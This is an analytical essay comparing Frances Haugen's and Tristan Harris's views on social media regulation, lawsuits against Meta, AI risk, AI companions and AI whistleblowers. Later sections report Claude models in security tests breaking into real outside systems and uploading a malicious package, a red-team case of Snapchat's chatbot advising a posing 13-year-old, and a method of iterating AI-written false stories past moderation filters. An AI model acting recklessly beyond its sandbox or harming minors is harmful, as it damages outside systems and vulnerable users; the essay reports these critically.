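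She contrasted this with two American state laws of 2023. Utah required parental supervision of minors' accounts, and Montana banned TikTok. Haugen called such laws "fences" and said technology companies are very good at running around them. A federal judge blocked Montana's ban before it took effect. Utah replaced its law in 2024, and another judge blocked the replacement. Both rulings relied on the First Amendment, an obstacle Haugen hadn't mentioned.

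Enforcement is a weakness of European law. Haugen told Sullivan that Ireland's data protection authority, which supervises many American companies under an earlier EU law, was "either unable or unwilling to act". The European Commission itself enforces the DSA for the largest platforms, but progress on Haugen's main interest, data for researchers, has been slow. The rules that let approved researchers request non-public data took effect only in October 2025. That month the Commission preliminarily found that Meta and TikTok were making it too hard for researchers to get even public data. In December 2025 it fined X €120 million, partly for the same reason.

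The United States has no equivalent law. Senators introduced PATA, the bill on data access for researchers, in December 2022 and again in June 2023. The second bill lapsed in January 2025 without a vote.

### Free speech, parents and bans for minors

In October 2026 Robby Soave of Reason asked Haugen whether platforms should have to stop people from organising around false or extreme beliefs. He also pressed her on parental responsibility and on Section 230, the US law that shields platforms from liability for what users post. According to the magazine's summary, her general answer was that the danger lies in design choices that reward virality and compulsive use, and that changing those choices can often reduce harm without censorship.

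In 2023 she had given Newcomer a fuller answer on free speech, saying that anyone who cares about it should demand to see how moderation systems work, because they make crude mistakes. She said Facebook had removed women's rights campaigners because its software misclassified posts about violence against women as violent. She said it had also restricted certain ideas about COVID-19 during the pandemic without publishing a list of them, which she thought made the ideas more alluring. This is a strong reply to people who fear biased moderation, but it doesn't fully answer Soave, since a law requiring platforms to rank posts in a certain way would also affect speech.

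On Section 230, Haugen wrote in 2021 that changes to the law "will not be sufficient". At the hearing, she supported one change, making companies liable for the consequences of their ranking decisions. The Supreme Court has since made this harder by saying in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024) that the First Amendment protects a platform that selects and orders posts by its own standards. The Court did not decide whether that protection covers algorithms that respond only to users' behaviour, and engagement-based ranking comes close to that description.

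Haugen bases her case against leaving the problem to parents on the companies' incentives. Netflix pays for bandwidth and licences, she told Sullivan, so it gains nothing when subscribers watch more than they enjoy. An app funded by advertising gains from every extra minute, even if a child does badly in maths the next day. She also objects to making parents monitor their children, and complained that Utah's law left children with no privacy.

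Even so, she opposes sweeping bans on social media for minors, perhaps for reasons she gave in 2023. She said then that checking identity documents doesn't work and threatens civil liberties, though she didn't explain the technical problem. She said a technologist could find children under 13 in 10 or 15 other ways. Some children write in their profiles that they are in fourth grade, and others report classmates' accounts to punish them. Software could learn from those accounts to find the rest. She thinks companies don't do this because the first platform to remove young children would lose the next generation of users to its rivals. Her approach seems less intrusive than checking everyone's documents, but companies would still have to analyse children's behaviour closely.

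### Lawsuits and the "big tobacco moment"

In her 2021 written evidence, Haugen compared Facebook with tobacco companies that had hidden the harm they caused. By 2023 she expected lawsuits, rather than Congress, to bring social media its "big tobacco moment". She told Sullivan that lawsuits could force companies to adopt known remedies and release data proving they had done so.

The first big results came in 2026. In March a New Mexico jury found that Meta had violated the state's consumer law 75,000 times and imposed the maximum penalty of $5,000 per violation, a total of $375 million. The New Mexico Department of Justice says it avoided Section 230 by suing over Meta's conduct and product design instead of users' posts, which is close to Haugen's distinction between design and content. Pascual reported that Meta and YouTube also lost a case over addiction in Los Angeles.

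In August the New Mexico judge also ruled that Meta's platforms were a public nuisance and ordered the company to pay $567 million. Tech Policy Press reports that Meta appealed against the jury's verdict and said it would appeal against this ruling too. The state's attorney general told News From The States that the appeal could take "months, if not years".

The largest result was a settlement on 26 August, a week into a federal trial in California. The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026) lists the main terms, and PBS describes the New Mexico order.

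| | New Mexico order | Settlement with the other states |
|---|---|---|
| Payment | $567 million | $12.1 billion to $17.1 billion over ten years |
| Default time limit for under-18s | 90 hours a month | Two hours a day, unless a parent lifts it |
| Other measures | Restrictions on AI chatbots; warnings | Overnight block; no counts of likes; optional non-personalised feed; independent auditor |
| Legal position in August 2026 | Meta planned to appeal; no deadline for the measures | A federal judge approved the deal |

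Reports differ on the size of Meta's settlement. Washington Examiner's *Meta agrees to pay up to $17.1 billion* reports that $5 billion of it depends on rival companies adopting similar protections. CyberInsider mentions a separate settlement of more than $460 million over user data, which probably accounts for the widely reported total of $18 billion. According to Law360's *Meta Judge Quickly OKs $17B Deal Over Social Media Harms*, the judge's approval covered the 29 states in the federal case. Ortutay, Chan and Huamani, in *META REACHES $18B SETTLEMENT WITH STATES*, count 48 states in the whole agreement. New Mexico had its own case, and Florida's attorney general thought the terms too weak.

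Haugen was right that the courts would act before Congress. The tobacco comparison fits less well. In 1998 the cigarette companies agreed to pay 46 states about $206 billion over 25 years and to open millions of internal documents to the public. Meta will pay at most $1.7 billion a year on average, about 1% of its revenue in 2024. Its auditor will report to the states, and a new research foundation will receive data only from users who agree to share it. These volunteers may differ from other teenagers, so this arrangement falls well short of the access Haugen sought for independent researchers in 2021.

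Many of the terms are also fences of the kind she criticised, and they protect only minors. Only one listed term, the optional feed, deals directly with ranking, and teenagers have to choose it. The time limit and overnight block initially last five years, while most other terms last ten. Lawsuits by individuals and school districts continue, and lawyers quoted in The Information's *Meta’s Settlement Ends One Big Battle But the Wider Legal War Looms* doubted that the deal would help Meta fight them.

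Haugen told Pascual in June 2026 that things had got worse. She said this after the two verdicts but before the settlement, so she wasn't judging the deal. She had a good case on access to data, since in 2024 Meta had shut down CrowdTangle, a tool that researchers and journalists used to track popular posts. By October she sounded more hopeful, telling Cadwalladr that "we have the ability to change a lot of things".

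## Where she and Tristan Harris agree and differ, on social media and on AI

Haugen and Tristan Harris blame the same advertising incentives for social media's harms and support many of the same remedies. Harris puts more weight on changing the business model, while Haugen wants to start by making companies disclose what they know. They sounded further apart on AI in 2023, when Harris warned of a dangerous race between labs and Haugen called doomsday scenarios hype. She has since begun supporting whistleblowers at AI companies.

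### Harris's case against the attention economy

In a 2017 TED talk, Harris explained how competition spreads a feature from one company to the next. YouTube autoplays the next video, and people watch for longer. Netflix loses viewing time and does the same with its next episode. Facebook then plays videos in the feed before anyone clicks on them. This can happen even if nobody at these companies wants people to lose sleep. A designer who leaves the feature out loses users to a rival, so well-meaning staff can't stop the harm by themselves.

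Harris gave a longer version to Robert Wiblin of the *80,000 Hours* podcast, in *Tristan Harris on the need to change the incentives of social media* (Wiblin and Keiran Harris, 2020). He said that a whale is worth more to a whaler dead than alive, and that in an economy that sells attention "we're the whale". In his view, people bring in more money when they are addicted and outraged than when they are thriving. He argued that even if half of all users became more compassionate, platforms would keep rewarding the few who still posted incendiary things.

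Wiblin objected that his native Australia had the same apps but didn't seem much angrier than it had been 10 or 15 years earlier. Harris replied that social media amplifies existing polarisation, so a country that starts out divided gets worse sooner. This is plausible, but it makes his theory hard to test, because the theory can explain both an angry country and a calm one.

### Two borrowed terms

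In its notes on Haugen's 2022 episode, the Center for Humane Technology calls the pressure on Facebook an "embedded growth obligation". The term comes from Eric Weinstein, a mathematician and podcaster. He introduced it on a talk show in January 2017, according to *Embedded Growth Obligations*, a page on the fan site The Portal Wiki. He meant a structure that an institution builds while growing and that works only if growth continues. Once growth slows, leaders must find more growth or lie about it, and the institution tends to become exploitative.

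The idea fits Facebook only loosely, because Haugen's account makes putting growth ahead of safety sound more like a choice than an obligation. The company was still growing fast when she left, and she says it could easily have afforded more safety work. She told WBUR that its profit margin was usually above 20%, and that a few million dollars more a year would have paid for enough people to work on problems such as genocide. Before the 2020 election, staff charted about 60 areas of risk and marked some 50 of them red, but had enough people to tackle only 10. Haugen said Facebook could have moved staff from advertising for a couple of months. In London she told the Joint Committee on the draft Online Safety Bill that the company wouldn't give up even "slivers" of growth for safety.

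The other term, "leverage points", is in the Center's notes on the 2021 episode. It comes from the environmental scientist Donella Meadows, who used it for places in a complex system where a small shift can change everything else. Her essay first appeared in 1997, and Nonprofit Quarterly's *places to intervene in a system* (1997) reprints it. In a later version, Meadows (1999), in *Places to Intervene in a System*, ranked twelve such places, with the first as the most powerful. Haugen's and Harris's proposals fall roughly here:

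| Rank | Type of change | Proposal |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | Weakening a self-reinforcing loop | Limits on resharing (both) |
| 6 | Who gets information | Data for outsiders (Haugen's priority) |
| 5 | Rules | New legal duties for platforms (both) |
| 3 | The system's goal | Ending the reliance on advertising (Harris) |

This ranking seems to favour Harris, but the Center adds that the more powerful changes are usually harder to make. Disclosure alone can also achieve a lot. After a 1986 US law made factories publish their toxic emissions, reported emissions fell by about 40% within a few years, although the law set no limits on them.

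### Cause, remedy and reform

Haugen used to put more of the blame on Facebook. In 2023 she told WBUR that Facebook's management system "devalued human judgment", whereas TikTok, which relies even more on algorithms, at least recognised that its choices were serious. Harris's theory suggests that competition would push the two companies towards the same behaviour. By October 2026 Haugen was closer to his view, telling Connor that there was nothing "intrinsically special about Facebook".

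Harris told Wiblin that society should wind down the advertising model in the long run, and compared it to fossil fuels, which he thought needed a ten-year wind-down plan. He suggested giving platforms a duty like a doctor's or lawyer's to act in people's interests, which would stop them from using what they know about users to sell influence over them. He also raised the idea of Congress forcing large platforms to switch to subscriptions, with a subsidised basic version, though he called this "very aggressive". Wiblin doubted that anyone could define when Facebook was acting in users' interests, and feared that regulators would abuse the power to decide. Harris agreed that this was very difficult to define.

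Subscriptions might also achieve less than Harris hopes. Netflix made its money from subscriptions when it adopted the autoplay feature he uses as an example. This is also awkward for Haugen, who has said that Netflix gains nothing when people watch more than they enjoy.

In 2021, the Center for Humane Technology described transparency as Haugen's "main push". Harris wants it too, but he called it "table stakes", meaning the minimum. He gave a good argument for Haugen's priority when he told Wiblin that only the companies can measure many of the harms, and that they have every reason not to, because they become responsible for what they find.

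They differ mainly in emphasis, but they do disagree about how much a company can change while it still sells advertising. Haugen expects published figures, fines and lawsuits to change it, while Harris expects only cosmetic changes, such as Instagram's move to hide the number of likes. Meta's 2026 settlement supports each of them in part, because the company agreed to real limits on teenagers' use but kept its advertising business.

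Both think Facebook could reform. In 2021 Haugen still wanted to work there, according to the Center, and saw regulation as a way to help the company balance the public's interests against its shareholders'. Harris pointed out that Zuckerberg's voting control would let him change Facebook even if it lost a lot of revenue. Harris thought Zuckerberg wouldn't do so while "in denial", and suggested that job applicants pressure him by asking in interviews how Facebook planned to change its business model.

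### The Council for Responsible Social Media

Haugen and Harris appeared together in Washington in October 2022 at the launch of the Council for Responsible Social Media. Issue One, a group that campaigns for political reform, set up the council with religious leaders, public health experts, national security figures and former politicians from both parties.

The Center's summary of their conversation connects harm to children with harm to countries. In its words, "ethnic violence videos escalate to civil war" just as food videos lead to pro-anorexia content. The comparison is too simple, because test accounts can show recommendations drifting from recipes to anorexia but can't show that a video led to a war.

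The remedies in the summary, small obstacles to sharing and PATA, are the ones Haugen usually proposes. None would end advertising, although Harris had been arguing for that two years earlier. A coalition of both parties probably needed modest proposals, and Harris had long supported limits on sharing.

### "The AI Dilemma" and the "hype machine"

Harris and Aza Raskin gave their talk "The AI Dilemma" in San Francisco in March 2023. They described social media as humanity's "first contact" with AI, because AI ranks the feeds, and said humanity had lost. They described AI that creates text, images and voices as the second contact. They argued that any technology that gives its owners power starts a race, and that the race ends in tragedy unless the competitors coordinate.

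Early in the talk, Harris and Raskin said a survey had found that half of AI researchers saw at least a 10% chance of human extinction because people fail to control AI. This was misleading, since fewer than 200 researchers had answered the question, which also covered outcomes short of extinction. But they spent most of the talk on nearer dangers, such as cloned voices, scams and automated propaganda. They wanted companies to slow the public release of new models, but did not ask them to stop research.

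Four months later, WBUR's presenter asked Haugen why she had spoken of backing away from the "AI hype ledge". She replied that people who predicted the end of the world were describing problems "at least 20, if not 30" years away, and she called those who went on television to talk about AI designing viruses or launching nuclear weapons "the hype machine". She said AI was already powerful enough to "destroy society" by flooding it with propaganda and making people distrust their neighbours.

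Haugen didn't mention Harris, but much of his talk concerned the same dangers. They differed on what to do first. She wanted to fix social media immediately, because Facebook and developers in China and the United Arab Emirates had already published models that anyone could download. Harris and Raskin proposed releasing new models more slowly, which would do nothing about those already published.

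### How removal notices could help attackers

Haugen also predicted that content moderation would soon stop working. Her argument starts with research showing that a little carefully chosen noise can make software mistake a picture of a panda for another animal. To fool a platform's filters in the same way, an attacker needs to know which attempts succeed. The DSA gives users the right to know when a platform removes or demotes their posts. An attacker could therefore have an AI write many versions of a false story, read the notices, and keep adjusting the text until one got through.

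Suppose a filter has a 95% chance of catching each version, independently of the others. An attacker who tries 60 versions has about a 95% chance of getting at least one past it. They can post that version from many accounts until the platform updates its filter.

Harris had raised a similar problem in 2020, telling Wiblin that if Facebook made its algorithms fully transparent, people would use AI to find every way to game them. Both have therefore recognised a risk in the openness they want, though it is probably smaller than Haugen suggested. Attackers could always check whether a post was still up, so the notices mainly help them detect demotion, which is harder to see. Platforms can also block accounts that submit dozens of versions. Her argument better supports safety by design, since a limit on resharing works regardless of how someone words a post.

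The influence campaigns that OpenAI disclosed offer a partial test. In *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (October 2026), The Record reported that Russian operators had set up a front research centre in Latin America and used ChatGPT to fake leaked documents. Some of their claims spread far enough that officials denied them. Iranian operators placed nearly 100 articles under the names of seven invented journalists, but the operators' AI-written comments on social media drew little attention.

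These campaigns show that propagandists use AI, as Haugen expected, and that producing text cheaply doesn't guarantee an audience. The more successful one relied on a front organisation and local staff, which are old methods. The cases provide little evidence about filters. OpenAI can catch only people who use its products, so its reports would not include propagandists who run downloadable models, which worried Haugen most.

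### Her twenty-year forecast

Other evidence from 2026 counts against Haugen's timetable. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) describes four cases in which its Claude models broke into real outside systems during security tests. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation, but a setup mistake had connected them to the internet. One model uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic concluded that the models had discounted signs that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly, but it found no attempt at concealment.

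In 2023, Haugen treated uncontrolled AI as a problem for the 2040s or later, but these incidents show that a mild form of it already exists. They also support her claim that AI doesn't have to be "infinitely smart" to do dangerous things. They don't show that AI is close to causing a catastrophe, or that the models meant any harm, since the models were carrying out hacking tasks that people had given them.

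### AI companions for minors

In June 2026 Haugen told Pascual that the next big legal battle would be over the AI friends that minors talk to. The same week, ElHuffPost's *Tenemos muy poca idea de lo que significa tener 14 años* (2026) quoted her in Spanish as saying that "synthetic friends" are normal for teenagers. A 2025 survey by Common Sense Media, an American children's media group, partly supports that claim. It found that 72% of American teenagers had tried an AI companion, but only about a third used one for social interaction or relationships.

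Harris and Raskin had raised the subject three years earlier in "The AI Dilemma." They described how Raskin posed as a 13-year-old girl and told Snapchat's chatbot about a planned trip with a 31-year-old man, and how the chatbot advised her on making her first sexual experience special.

The legal battle had also begun before Haugen predicted it. In October 2024 a Florida mother sued the chatbot company Character.AI over the suicide of her 14-year-old son. The cases have since spread to general-purpose chatbots. Mills (2026), in *AI Agents Child Safety Sparks Laws and Lawsuits*, reports that eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026, alleging that ChatGPT had coached minors towards self-harm. Psychologists whom Pascual interviewed for *AI-powered digital friends, the new threat to teenagers’ mental health* (2026) considered it highly dangerous for young people to rely on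 chatbots for emotional support.

AI companions fit Haugen's idea of an opaque system even better than feeds do, because each conversation is private and the software writes it for one person. Lawsuits over companions may be easier to bring, because Section 230 protects companies from liability for what users post, while a chatbot's replies come from the company's own product.

In *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, a report for a technology policy think tank, Ambrose (2026) writes that state legislators have introduced nearly 100 bills on chatbot safety and complains that many copy age checks and blanket bans from social media laws. Haugen also dislikes such measures, though she would be less willing than Ambrose to rely on parents.

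### Whistleblowers at AI companies

Hinchliffe reported in *Fortune* that by October 2026 Haugen was supporting whistleblowers at AI companies. Two days before that article, *Here & Now* ran an interview under a headline, published by WKNO, that gave her view in the programme's words as "helping whistleblowers is the best hope to rein in AI". She told Cadwalladr that "It's not free to keep a secret" and that people are human beings first, citizens second and employees third, an appeal that applies to any company.

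She was speaking after a series of departures from AI companies. In September Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic with a post that drew 159 million views, according to Newton's *The AI safety vibe shift* (2026). Coxon wrote that people building AI "earnestly believe it could kill us all", and a senior colleague publicly agreed (Gold, Goillandeau and Goldman, *‘Gambling with our lives’*, 2026). David Robinson, who led transparency work on OpenAI's safety team, also quit and argued that laboratories should operate like nuclear plants (Constantin, *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*, 2026). Common Dreams' *'Looks Like They're Firing Whistleblowers'* (2026) covered reports that OpenAI had dismissed other safety experts.

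These departures make "hype machine" a less convincing description. Newton grants that it is reasonable to suspect AI companies of marketing when they warn about their own products, but someone who gives up a job to issue the same warning has less of a commercial motive. Sincere people can still be wrong, and a resignation letter is weaker evidence than the internal research Haugen took from Facebook.

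Future whistleblowers may also have less legal protection than she had. She could take her documents to the Securities and Exchange Commission as evidence that Facebook had misled investors. In a 2024 open letter, current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind pointed out that ordinary whistleblower protections cover illegal activity, while many of the risks that worried them were not yet regulated.

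Harris still explains AI in terms of competition. In a 2025 TED talk, he argued for a "narrow path" between spreading AI's power so widely that nobody can control its misuse and concentrating it in a few hands. He has since asked two China experts on Your Undivided Attention whether China and the United States are racing towards the same goal. On his theory, a whistleblower at one company won't stop its rivals. But rivals who agree to slow down need a way to detect cheating, and employees who can safely report it would be one of their few sources.
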